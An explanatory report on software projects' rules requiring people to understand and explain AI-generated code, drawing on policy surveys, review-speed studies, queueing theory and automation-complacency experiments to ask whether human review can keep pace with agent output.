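# Rules that require people to understand and explain AI-generated work: can they hold as output grows?

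## What do the rules require, and why were they made?

Many software projects, some employers and some laws require a named person to understand AI-generated work and be able to explain it before it is accepted. Such a rule is a comprehension gate, and it may apply to the author, the reviewer or both. Most of the written examples come from open-source software, where anyone may read a program's source code and propose changes, and most are less than a year old. AI systems produce more work, and harder work, every year, while people read and reason at roughly the speed they always have. If someone must understand every piece of work, the amount people can hand to AI depends on how fast they can understand it.

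### From author to merge

Programmers keep a codebase in a repository, often on the hosting site GitHub. To change the code, a contributor edits a copy and submits the edits as a pull request, which shows them line by line against the existing code. Automated tests run, and one or more maintainers, the people with authority over the repository, read the edits, ask questions and request revisions. They then either merge the pull request into the codebase or close it. The maintainers of Docusaurus, a tool for building documentation websites, publish typical instructions. They recommend agreeing on a proposal before any substantial change to existing code, and they ask contributors to limit each pull request to one purpose and about 300 changed lines and to describe how they tested it.

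Tests catch the faults that someone thought to test for, and the maintainer has to check the rest by reading the change. Robles and German (2026), in *You can contribute if you*, describe this as judging whether the change solves a problem worth solving, whether it fits the project's technical direction, and whether the team can maintain it over the long term.

The author's part of this sequence changes when they use an agent, an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Given a description of a bug, an agent can search the repository, write the edits, run the tests and open the pull request. It can also draft the pull request's description and, later, the replies to reviewers, but a maintainer still has to read the submission. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, cite estimates that put the adoption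 of coding agents in early 2026 at close to 30% on GitHub overall and 76% in new projects.

Maintainers also lost a source of information. When writing a plausible change took days, they could infer from the effort that a contributor had probably done enough work to make acceptance likely, and that a newcomer with a weak first attempt might still be worth teaching. Robles and German argue that AI weakens both signals because it makes polished code easy to produce and can also supply the tests, the justification and the answers to reviewers. The lead maintainer of Ghostty, a terminal emulator (a window for typing text commands), made the same complaint. In *Updated AI usage policy for contributions*, mitchellh (2026) wrote that agents had removed the "natural effort-based backpressure" on careless submissions, and gave an impression, not a count, that bad ones had grown tenfold or more.

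### Reading, understanding and explaining

The rules that followed mix demands to read, understand and explain the code. Reading means going through the text of the change once. Understanding is a lasting ability to predict what the code will do in cases nobody has tried, see what else in the program it touches, and alter it without breaking it. Explaining means giving an account of the code to somebody else.

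Reading code, understanding it and explaining it are different things. A tired contributor can read 800 lines and retain almost nothing. Another can understand a design thoroughly without reading every line, and a third can give a fluent explanation by repeating the agent's own summary. *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (Cro, 2026) describes the third case from the reviewers' side. People submitted changes to the programming language Zig, denied using AI, and then answered reviewers' questions with an AI model's mistaken replies.

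A contributor can also publicly fail all but the weakest version of the test. In November 2025, the programmer stein (2025) quoted remarks from a pull request to the programming language OCaml. The contributor had "carefully shepherded AI over the course of several days" but wrote about one choice, "Beats me. AI decided to do so and I didn't question it." The contributor had been present throughout but could not give the reason for that choice.

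The rules require contributors to understand the work they submit, not the AI model that produced it. A contributor can fully explain a sorting function while knowing nothing about the neural network that generated it. How a network's internal numbers produce its output is a separate research problem, called interpretability.

### LLVM: a contribution must be worth its review

LLVM is a collection of components for building compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions a processor can run. Its maintainers added the policy to the repository in LLVM's *[docs] Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*, where they gave as their motive the growing volume of AI-assisted "nuisance contributions" they had seen during 2025. The first draft, by the maintainer Reid Kleckner, limited newcomers to 150 lines of code, not counting tests, according to It's FOSS.

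In a second proposal, *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy*, Kleckner dropped the number and asked instead that every contribution have a person behind it who understands the work and can answer reviewers' questions, so that no contributor would have to reply that a language model did it and they did not know why. Alex, in *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy*, announced on behalf of LLVM's governing council that it had found broad support for the text and accepted it.

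LLVM's January 2026 policy lets contributors use any tools, but they must read and review all AI-generated code or text before asking anyone else to. They remain the authors, are fully accountable, and must be able to answer questions during review. They must also label substantial amounts of generated material. The policy covers design proposals, bug reports and review comments as well as code. It bans agents that act in the project's spaces without human approval.

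LLVM's maintainers want to avoid "extractive contributions", a term they took from Nadia Eghbal's book *Working in Public*. A contribution is extractive when reviewing and merging it takes more effort from the project's producers than it is worth to them. The maintainers' "golden rule" is therefore that a contribution should be worth more to the project than the time spent reviewing it. When authors check their work before submitting it, the change is more likely to be right, and reviewing it takes less effort because the reviewer finds fewer surprises and gets answers to questions.

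Human understanding is a means to an end in this scheme, and other means could serve. One of the maintainers' examples of a good contribution includes a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks compiler optimisations mathematically, so a reviewer can trust part of the change without working it out again. During the debate, one participant wanted a defined way to exempt narrow, well-tested automation. Others replied that the problem was contributors who did not understand their own pull requests, and that a later proposal could create an exception. By release 23.1, in August 2026, a later proposal had exempted a bot that uses language models to help maintain one set of LLVM's build files, and the maintainers had committed to judging any further exception by whether it was useful or made work for them.

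The policy also had some precedent in LLVM. Another participant in *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy* pointed out that the project had long discouraged bulk automated changes, even those made with a simple text-replacement script, unless the community had approved them first.

### Ghostty and Docusaurus: explain it yourself

Ghostty's *AI Usage Policy* sets a harder test. It requires the person submitting a change to "fully understand all code", and bars anyone who cannot explain, without AI tools, what the change does and how it interacts with the rest of the system. An explanation relayed from a model no longer counts, which closes the loophole that Cro ran into, at least in principle. Contributors may still use AI to reach that understanding, and Ghostty's contributing guide suggests that they question an agent about the codebase until they understand all the edge cases and effects of their changes.

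Ghostty applies this requirement only to outside contributors. It exempts its own maintainers on the ground that they have already shown good judgement, and much of the program was written with AI assistance. Newcomers must first describe in their own words what they want to change, and a maintainer must vouch for them before they can open a pull request. Since January 2026, outside contributors may use AI only on issues that the maintainers have already accepted. The maintainers therefore treat demonstrated understanding as a substitute for trust, and stop requiring it once they trust a contributor.

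Docusaurus says contributors "should be able to explain every line of the code", whoever or whatever wrote it, as quoted in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026). Taken literally, this rule requires more work as the change gets longer. Under Ghostty's rule, the work depends on how much of the system the change affects, since three lines in a central component can interact with everything. Palisadoes' *AI Use Policy* requires less than either. The author has to understand the core ideas from end to end and justify the design, which a person might manage for a long but repetitive change without studying each line.

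### Bans, and projects that ask for nothing

Some projects refuse AI-generated work altogether, often for reasons that would remain even if the contributor understood the work and could explain it. In *To Ban or not to Ban?*, a study of the governance texts of 67 prominent projects, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) cite QEMU, an emulator that lets one computer imitate another, and the operating system NetBSD. QEMU declines AI-generated code because the copyright status of such code is unsettled. NetBSD presumes it to be "tainted code" that developers may not commit without prior written approval.

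Zig's ban has a different rationale. Cro compares reviewing a newcomer's work to poker, where one plays the person and not the cards. Reviewing a first pull request often takes a maintainer more effort than writing the change directly, and the project recovers that effort only if the newcomer stays and becomes trusted. Cro concedes that a good contributor might use AI, but reports that the overwhelming majority of AI-based submissions to Zig were poor, including first-time pull requests of 10,000 lines. He considers it irrational to bet on AI users while plenty of other people want to contribute. The ban may keep out useful work. The software developer Willison (2026) noted that Bun, a program for running JavaScript, had made its own copy of Zig compile Bun four times faster and did not plan to offer the work back, citing the ban. A Zig core contributor answered that the project would have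 rejected that change anyway for reasons related to the language's design, which weakens the case as evidence of a loss.

At the other end, the maintainers of gemini-voyager tell contributors that they "do not need to fully understand every line" an agent generates, and those of plate, a text-editing toolkit, welcome "vibe-coded" pull requests, meaning code accepted from an AI with little or no inspection. Hora and colleagues found that only nine of 281 projects with AI policies explicitly accept medium or low human involvement. ClickHouse, a database, is permissive in another way. Its contributors don't have to disclose AI use, which its maintainers regard as no more remarkable than the choice of a keyboard.

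### How common the rules are

In May 2026 Hora and Robbes published a survey of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories that met a minimum standard of activity (stars are users' bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity). They searched contribution guides and dedicated policy files for AI-related terms, read the matches by hand and found 118 AI policies. Sixty welcomed AI-assisted contributions, 32 permitted them without encouragement and 26 discouraged them, so 78% allowed AI. Of the 118 policies, 51% required disclosure and 74% required a human in the loop.

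The 74% is a share of the policies, not of the projects: 88 repositories in 1,000 required a human in the loop, and the search found no AI policy for nearly nine in ten. Requiring a human in the loop is also weaker than requiring understanding. Hora and Robbes counted the testing tool Selenium, whose contributors must "read, review, and understand all AI-assisted output", but they also counted Storybook, a workshop for building interface components, because it requires a real person behind every pull request. A person can meet that requirement after only glancing at an agent's work, so fewer than 74% of the policies require understanding.

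The larger follow-up by Hora and colleagues, in September 2026, also does not report separately how many policies require understanding. It covers 281 policies, from 2,000 repositories and 36 well-known projects and organisations. It found that 83.3% permitted or encouraged AI in code, 14.9% forbade it, and 67.3% required a "high" level of human involvement, a category that combines review, understanding and testing. It is clearer that the practice is new. Of 92 dedicated policy files the researchers tracked, 84 dated from 2026, and maintainers had already revised about half.

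*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research in which projects with explicit policies had more disclosure of AI use and richer discussion during review. It is hard to tell whether the policies caused this, because projects that write policies may simply be better run.

### Four reasons, and the limit each one sets

Maintainers give four main reasons for wanting a person who understands the work. Each puts a different limit on delegation, which means handing a task to an AI system and accepting its output in place of one's own work.

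The most common reason for the rules is the demand on reviewers' time. Robles and German examined the rules of 209 projects. Of the 42 that prohibit AI, 34 cite the burden on maintainers, as do 30 of the 34 that allow it under conditions. These counts are approximate. An AI model made the first classification and the researchers checked it by hand, but they still quote Ghostty, which welcomes AI, among the prohibiting projects. The complaint is consistent across projects. Yang and colleagues quote the maintainers of FastAPI, a toolkit for building web services, who compare low-effort AI submissions to "a Denial-of-service attack on our human effort". They also report that more than 80 developers petitioned for a ban after a member of the steering committee of Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, submitted a 19,000-line pull request generated with an AI agent. That pull request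 was about 63 times the size that Docusaurus advises. The maintainers of webpack, a tool that bundles code for websites, have adopted LLVM's passage on extractive contributions almost word for word.

The rule limits how many changes a contributor can submit. If a contributor needs half an hour to understand a typical change and has six hours a day, they can honestly submit twelve changes a day, however many the agent writes. Reviewers are limited to their total hours divided by the hours each review takes, and the project can merge no more than the smaller of the two limits. Neither limit depends on how fast the agent writes code. An agent can shorten the half hour by answering questions about the code, as Ghostty permits, but it cannot cut that time to zero unless the contributor stops understanding the change.

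Critics of the rules want to reduce the reviewers' work. In *Rethinking the AI-Tool Use Policy for the agentic era*, a discussion on the forum of the software company Modular, a contributor argued that better written instructions for agents, and automated checks before a maintainer looks at anything, would do this. Maintainers could well get through more changes as a result, but an author would still need half an hour to understand each change. To remove that limit too, a project has to stop requiring authors to understand their changes, as some companies have done by no longer reading every line.

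The second reason is accountability. Yang and colleagues found that maintainers mean having someone who can defend the change, revise it, and deal with what goes wrong, more than having someone to blame. The maintainers of CloudNativePG, which runs databases on clusters of machines, therefore don't accept "The AI generated it" as an answer. A law can impose a comparable duty on the person overseeing an AI system. The limit here is how much each named person can understand. Adding agents does not add anyone who can answer for the work, and a person who signs for more than they understand is accountable in name only. For the same reason, some projects also restrict AI use in discussions. Under web-platform-tests' *Policy for LLM (AI) Use*, contributors may use AI for code but must write pull request descriptions and replies themselves, and must set apart and label any generated text they include.

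Code also has to be maintained for years after it is merged. Cro notes that Zig expects contributors to remain responsible for their code for a while after the merge, because some faults surface only later. Robles and German warn that AI-generated contributions can look correct at review and still leave a team with code it does not understand. Comprehension debt is a common name for the gap between what a team understands of its system and what it needs to understand to change it safely. The limit on what a team can understand applies to all the code it has accumulated, not just the changes its reviewers receive each day. A team could find time to approve every change this month and still own more code by the end of the year than its members can understand.

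The last reason for the rules is to train newcomers. LLVM's maintainers review beginners' work partly to train future maintainers, and they observe that a beginner who passes review comments on to a language model learns nothing from them. They also forbid using AI to fix issues labelled "good first issue". An agent could probably fix many of these in an afternoon, but they are seldom urgent, and the maintainers keep them open so that people can learn the codebase by fixing them.

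## How much can reviewers take in, and how much is arriving?

A project's review capacity is the amount of work its people can check in a day at a given depth. It depends largely on how fast they can read code carefully, which researchers began measuring in the 1970s. The figures for how much code now arrives are much newer, and most come from companies that build or sell AI.

### How fast people can read code with care

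The best-known early figures come from IBM. Fagan's 1976 paper, *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, described a formal inspection by about four people, normally a moderator, the designer, the programmer and a tester. Each first studied the material alone. They then met, and a reader, usually the programmer, paraphrased the work aloud, covering every piece of logic at least once, while the group looked for errors. For operating system code, Fagan gave rates of 125 lines an hour for the private study and 150 for the meeting. Most teams found fewer errors after two hours, so he advised holding at most two meetings a day, of up to two hours each.

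At those rates, each participant needs 8 hours to prepare for 1,000 lines and another 6 hours and 40 minutes to inspect them. For a team of four, that is almost 59 hours of work, not counting time spent fixing errors. A team that did nothing else could get through about 545 lines in an eight-hour day.

Fagan called these rates conservative, and programmers inspected simpler code much faster. When the insurance company Aetna inspected a business program of 4,439 statements, its programmers prepared at 709 statements an hour and inspected at 539. Their design and code inspections still caught 82% of all errors found by the end of the program's first six months in use.

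Thirty years later, the networking company Cisco tried a lighter method on its conferencing software. Instead of meeting, reviewers read each change on screen and typed comments beside the lines, using a tool made by SmartBear. SmartBear analysed 2,500 reviews by 50 developers over ten months. *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, its report in AgileConnection, found that reviewers recorded far fewer defects per 1,000 lines once a review covered more than 200 lines. SmartBear concluded that anyone going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably wasn't looking at the code. It recommended reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at once, reading no faster than 300 to 500 lines an hour, and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes.

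SmartBear had an interest in the answer. The developer Conley wrote in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* that the report seemed a bit like a sales pitch, since Cisco ended up using SmartBear's own product. Reviewers may also record fewer defects per line in a long change either because they are tired or because long changes contain more repetitive edits with little in them to get wrong. If the 2,500 reviews covered 3.2 million lines, as SmartBear stated, the average review was 1,280 lines, more than three times the recommended maximum. Either a few enormous changes pulled the average up or Cisco's developers often went well past the limit.

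Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of programs, 371 in one and 246 in the other, from the Personal Software Process, a training method in which programmers log their time and errors and review their own work. Slower reviewers removed more defects, even after the analysis allowed for differences in ability. At 200 lines an hour or less, reviewers caught more than half of the defects in their code but still missed a large minority, even though they had written the programs themselves.

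Lines per hour may also be the wrong thing to count. For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird observed, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft and sorted hundreds of their review comments by hand. Reviews found fewer defects than people expected and did more to spread knowledge of the code around the team. Reviewers' main difficulty was understanding the change and the surrounding code, and the tools of the time met few of their needs.

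Figures from Google suggest the same. Its researchers reported in 2018 that the median change altered only 24 lines, which a reviewer reading 400 lines an hour would finish in under four minutes. Yet *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) cites Google research showing that the average change takes its author about 60 minutes of active work between sending it for review and submitting it. A median and an average from different years aren't exactly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that reading the lines is a small part of the work, with the rest spent on questions, answers and revisions.

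All of these researchers studied code that people wrote, and the writer was usually available to explain it, as in Fagan's meetings, where the programmer was in the room. A reviewer of an agent's work may have nobody to ask who knows why the code is the way it is, which would make reading slower. But an agent can summarise a change or answer questions about it in seconds. So the old rates are only rough estimates of how fast a person can follow unfamiliar logic. They are a better guide to how long a change can be before a reader's attention gives out, since that depends on the reader and not on who wrote the code.

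### How much more code is arriving

At Meta, each developer now produces about three times as much code to review as a year earlier. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reported that significant lines per change merged by a person rose by 105.9% in a year, and changes per developer per month rose by 51%. It attributed more than 80% of the growth to agents. Together, the two increases multiply the code per developer by about 3.1 (2.059 × 1.51). A developer who spent five hours a week reading colleagues' code would now need more than fifteen.

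That estimate assumes that the two averages describe the same set of changes, although Adams and colleagues gave the line count only for changes that a person merged. It also assumes that a line takes as long to read as it did a year ago, that reviewers still read every line, and that the ratio of reviewers to authors has not changed. If much of the extra code is repetitive, the true increase in reading is smaller.

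Meta's engineers had a reason to stress the problem, because they were introducing an automated system that approves low-risk changes. But they also reported direct signs of strain, as the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has reported much faster growth. In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Wang (2026) reported that about 2,500 changes landed in the company's main repository each day in May 2026, and more than 30,000 in September. At ten minutes per change, reading them all would have taken about 52 people working eight hours a day in May and more than 625 in September. Many of the changes may be tiny or mechanical, so the real figure could be far lower, and Anthropic sells the coding agent that Wang's team builds. But the growth strained the company's machines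 as well as its reviewers. Anthropic has also reported that source control, the system that stores and combines everyone's changes, became its biggest development bottleneck as merges per day grew more than tenfold.

The amount of code written has grown faster than the number of releases that reach users. Bhati summarises research on more than 100,000 GitHub developers by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who estimated that the move to autonomous agents raised the number of commits, or saved edits, by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by only 30%. Review is one possible reason for the difference. Testing, deployment and a lack of demand for more releases could also hold releases back, and the figures can't separate these causes.

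### A queue close to its capacity

A team can fall behind well before the number of arriving changes exceeds the number it can review. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the reason. In its simplest model of a queue, the average time that a change spends in the system is

W = 1/(μ − λ)

Here λ is the average number of changes that arrive each day and μ is the number the team can review in a day. W is in days and includes both the wait and the review. The average number of unfinished changes is λ × W.

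For a team with capacity for 10 changes a day, the formula gives these results:

| Changes arriving each day | Average days in the system | Average number unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 | 99 |
| 10 or more | no limit | no limit |

Raising arrivals from 8 to 9.5, an increase of 19%, quadruples the delay. Changes arrive unevenly, and reviewers who have nothing to do on a quiet morning can't save that time for a busy afternoon. Reviewers with plenty of spare capacity soon clear the backlog from a busy spell, but those with little are still working through it when the next one starts. Once arrivals match or exceed capacity, the backlog grows for as long as they stay at that level.

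The formula assumes that changes arrive at random, that review times vary a good deal, and that the team reviews every change in order. Real teams move urgent work to the front and abandon some changes, so their delays are unlikely to match the table. But delays rise steeply near full capacity in almost any queue with uneven arrivals.

At Meta's growth rates, a team that can review 10 changes a day and receives 8 would be falling behind a year later. It would receive 51% more changes, or about 12 a day, and each would be about twice as long. If review time rises in proportion to length, the team could review only 4.9 a day. Its backlog would grow by about 7 changes every working day and pass 140 within a month.

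To get back to a half-day turnaround, the team would need capacity for about 14 changes a day, which would take 2.9 times as many reviewers as it has now. Hiring that many would work in this model, but the team would have to do it again after another year of the same growth.

### Waiting longer, reading less and skipping review

Backlogs seldom grow like that in practice, because people shorten the queue by reading faster and less carefully, or by letting some changes through unread. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) recorded both responses, along with longer waits, at a medium-sized software company.

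In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. He and colleagues obtained the records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and its median pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61. The number of reviewers had risen by only half, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer.

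The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%, while approvals without a comment stayed at about half of all pull requests. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The number of pull requests that received careful review rose, though more slowly than the total. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. The number that received a written human comment grew from about 39 to about 65, an increase of two-thirds, which is close to the growth in the number of reviewers. The number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. He and colleagues found the same pattern for individuals: the median reviewer kept making about three commented reviews a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Each reviewer seems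 to have had a fairly fixed amount of close attention to give, and nearly all of the additional pull requests received no written comment from a person.

Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, because a reviewer may read a change carefully, find nothing to say and approve it without comment. The thinner review also did not lead to an obvious rise in faults. The revert rate, the share of merged changes that people later undo, stayed roughly flat. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they point out that the revert rate misses many defects and is a poor measure of how easy the code will be to maintain. The company also had unusually good conditions, with unlimited spending on AI tools and many new repositories.

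Reviews took longer as well. After adjusting for size, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month. They received about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision. The researchers call this a bottleneck in review. It would probably have been worse if the company had not started approving some pull requests automatically.

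Open-source reviewers also took longer to respond and wrote less over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by AI agents. Together they completed 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025. The study split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. Between the two halves, the median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, and the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% between reviewers' first tenth of reviews and their last.

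The agents' pull requests had not become shorter, and approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell over the period. Yu and colleagues suspect that the pull requests waited longer and that reviewers spent less time inspecting them. They did not measure code quality directly, so some reviewers may have relaxed because the agents had improved, and others because a run of good results had made them less attentive.

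### What developers report about keeping up

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked reviewers whether they read as carefully as they wanted to, which records of approvals can't show. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* covers a large multinational software company where developers have ready access to AI tools. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft, which sells such tools, and the fourth did the research as an intern there.

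The researchers first interviewed 24 developers, most of them chosen because they did a lot of reviewing, and used the interviews to write a survey. In July and August 2026 they emailed 28,130 people who had recently commented on a repository, and 2,590 (9%) gave usable answers. The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review. To keep the survey short, the researchers gave different people different questions, and only those who had worked before AI-assisted coding compared the present with the past. Many of the comparisons below are therefore based on about 240 to 320 answers.

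All 24 interviewees had trouble keeping up with the volume and pace of reviews. In the survey, 3.4 times as many people agreed as disagreed that keeping up had been difficult. Asked how this had changed since AI-assisted coding arrived, 56% said it had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. The survey also asked about particular problems:

| What reviewers experienced | At least half the time | More often than before AI | Less often than before AI |
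|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| They felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| They reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| A poorly explained change took extra time to understand | 34% | 42% | 25% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
| The description lacked necessary context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
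| The change lacked evidence of adequate testing | 40% | 34% | 34% |

Nearly half of the respondents said they fell short of their own standard of thoroughness more often than before. One interviewee said of authors in a hurry, "they want an approval, they don't want a review." Others blamed managers who assumed that faster coding meant faster delivery and didn't account for review. Skipping review altogether was less of a problem at this company than at the one He and colleagues studied. Only 15% said that changes they had wanted to review often went in without their review, and the survey found no clear change in how often this happened.

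AI-assisted coding also improved some things. Descriptions lacked context less often, and respondents reported fewer cases of authors failing to act on review comments or repeating the same mistakes. Interviewees had complained about both of these failures. Newman and colleagues suggest that people who review a lot of code, and those who work on old codebases where AI does worse, may see them more often than a typical developer.

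Of the respondents, 56% said review left them more mentally drained than it used to, while 24% disagreed, and 53% said they had less patience and focus for it. Most (62%) also said reviewing felt less like an opportunity to mentor the author. Respondents were divided on whether it had become less valuable for keeping up an understanding of the codebase, with 43% agreeing and 38% disagreeing.

AI can do some of the reviewing, and most of these developers already used it that way. Of the 2,590 respondents, 82% had used AI for review themselves, and four-fifths of those did so at least half the time. Most said it helped, with 78% reporting that AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% that it had made them faster. But Newman and colleagues tested four measures of how much people used AI review or saw its comments, and none was associated with less difficulty keeping up. People who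 used AI for review at all reported slightly more difficulty than people who did not.

The most likely explanation is that overloaded reviewers are the ones who turn to AI. One interviewee had built a review agent after realising that reviews alone could fill eight hours a day. A survey taken at one point in time can't show how these people would have coped without the tools, so AI review may still save time, but the survey shows that widespread use had not solved the problem at this company.

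AI review also gives reviewers more to read. 53% of respondents said its comments were too long or too complicated at least half the time, and 54% said it missed some important issues at least that often. A reviewer who knows this has to check the comments and also look for what they missed. 28% found AI feedback difficult or slow to verify at least half the time, and 46% worried at least that often that their own review had been insufficient after they relied on it.

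All of this is self-reported, and people may misremember how review felt two or three years earlier. Those who were struggling may also have been more willing to answer. But the survey reached people in 45 countries, and their reports of larger changes, slower progress and shallower reading agree with the records that He and colleagues and Yu and colleagues collected.

### Harder changes need particular reviewers

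The limit discussed so far is reviewers' hours, and a company with enough money can buy more of them. Difficulty is a second limit, and its simplest effect is to slow review. In Fagan's figures, teams using the same method inspected 539 statements an hour of a business program but only 150 lines an hour of an operating system. At those rates, a team that could review 10 of the easier changes a day could review fewer than 3 harder ones of the same length. If developers hand harder tasks to agents, the team can review fewer changes a day, even if the number arriving stays the same.

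Adding reviewers often doesn't make up for slower reading on hard changes, because only some reviewers know the code well enough to review them. Imagine a team of ten in which only two people know the code that handles payments. Together they can review 5 changes to it a day, and agents start to produce 6. The payments backlog would grow by one a day even if the other eight people were idle. Ten more general reviewers would make no difference until some of them had learned the payments code.

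Newman and colleagues' interviewees described changes of this kind, which passed the tests and fixed the reported problem but did harm that only someone who knew the wider system could see. In one case, an AI-written fix would have broken the way nearly everyone viewed their email, and the team noticed the problem only after adding the fix to the codebase.

Splitting a large change among several reviewers makes it easy to miss faults in how its parts work together. If five reviewers each take 400 lines of a 2,000-line change, each stays within SmartBear's limit, but none has read more than one part. Fagan's four inspectors, by contrast, all read the same code, so adding people gave the team more chances to spot an error but did not make it faster. The same problem arises between separate changes. One interviewee's team had several interdependent pull requests open at once, so reviewers could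 not tell what merging any one of them would do.

The survey offers some support for the idea that reviewers lack understanding as well as time. Newman and colleagues asked people which measures they had seen used and which two had helped most. While 31% had seen more people or hours assigned to review, only 11% put this in their top two. Slightly more, 36%, had seen reviewers given more context about what the author intended, and 26% put that in their top two. For expecting authors to review their own work first, the figures were 41% and 27%. Time still matters, because respondents also rated setting aside more of it among the most useful ways to manage their own attention.

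AI may even leave reviewers with a larger share of difficult work. In the survey, 71% said their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Several interviewees welcomed this, since automated tools now catch many of the small faults that used to take up their time. But 56% also said they spent more effort checking that a change solved the right problem, and 44% said authors discussed the design with them in advance less than they used to, while 20% disagreed. Reviewers may therefore first see the design in the finished code. When nobody available can follow that design, extra reviewers do not help until one of them has learned the system. Until then, the project must either refuse the change or accept it on evidence other than a reviewer's understanding.

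## Why do people miss more when the AI is usually right?

Even a reviewer who has plenty of time and knows the code well can miss faults, and people tend to miss a larger share when faults are rare. Engineers met this problem in factories and cockpits decades before anyone reviewed an agent's code. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described companies that automate an industrial process because the system does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that the system is working properly. Citing experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge argued that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

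Operators who only watch also get out of practice, and their knowledge of the process fades. Bainbridge therefore suggested that operators of the most successful systems may need the most training, because they seldom have to step in.

The same thing can happen to someone who reviews an AI's work. If the AI makes few errors, most checks find nothing. Suppose a reviewer takes ten minutes over each change. If one review in 14 turns up a fault, the reviewer finds one every two hours and twenty minutes on average. If only one in 125 does, it takes almost 21 hours. Other work with a quicker return is waiting, so the reviewer starts to read the AI's changes faster or less attentively, and then passes a faulty one. They may not hear about it for months, if ever, so the missed fault looks like one more success and gives them another reason to relax.

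This reduced checking of a machine that is usually right is called automation complacency. A related term, automation bias, covers errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which people follow the machine's output despite evidence against it.

### Divided attention in simulated cockpits

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports an experiment in which 40 people flew a simple simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand. An automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and the participants had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed high or stayed low for some participants, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

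After about 20 minutes, people whose automated routine had constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. But when monitoring was their only task, participants caught failures very efficiently however reliable the routine was. Boredom alone does not explain the result, because monitoring with nothing else to do is surely duller. People missed failures when other work competed for their attention and the routine behaved predictably. High accuracy may not be necessary for this effect, because the constant group included people whose routine had consistently low reliability.

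Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured the two kinds of automation bias in an experiment published in 1999. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes how 80 students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while also watching gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

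Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Yet they gave more correct responses overall, 88.7 out of 100 compared with 83.7, because the aid helped them so much with the other 88 events.

The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it was about 81% reliable at announcing events when it was 94% reliable, but they still relied on it heavily. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds, although this is only a correlation.

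A second experiment, with 144 students, tested several remedies. Some students worked in pairs and some alone. Some were told in training that they must verify the aid's instructions, and half saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction. None of this reduced errors of omission, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Only teaching students about both kinds of error, and how to avoid them, reduced errors of commission. Students taught this way followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Those told that they must verify followed 3.31, which was not reliably different from the result of ordinary training.

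These results suggest that simply telling people to check may not be enough. LLVM's policy, for example, requires contributors to read and review all generated code. The instruction may work better in practice, because a programmer whose name is on the change has more reason to obey it than a student flying a simulator for course credit. Adding a second person also didn't help in the simulator, so projects that rely on two approvals may have the same problem, although the co-pilots had to do arithmetic problems as well as watch the instruments.

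In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on complacency and automation bias and explained both largely by attention. Complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They found it in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. They also found automation bias in experts and in teams, and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Skitka's result suggests that good training can make errors of commission less common, though many remain.

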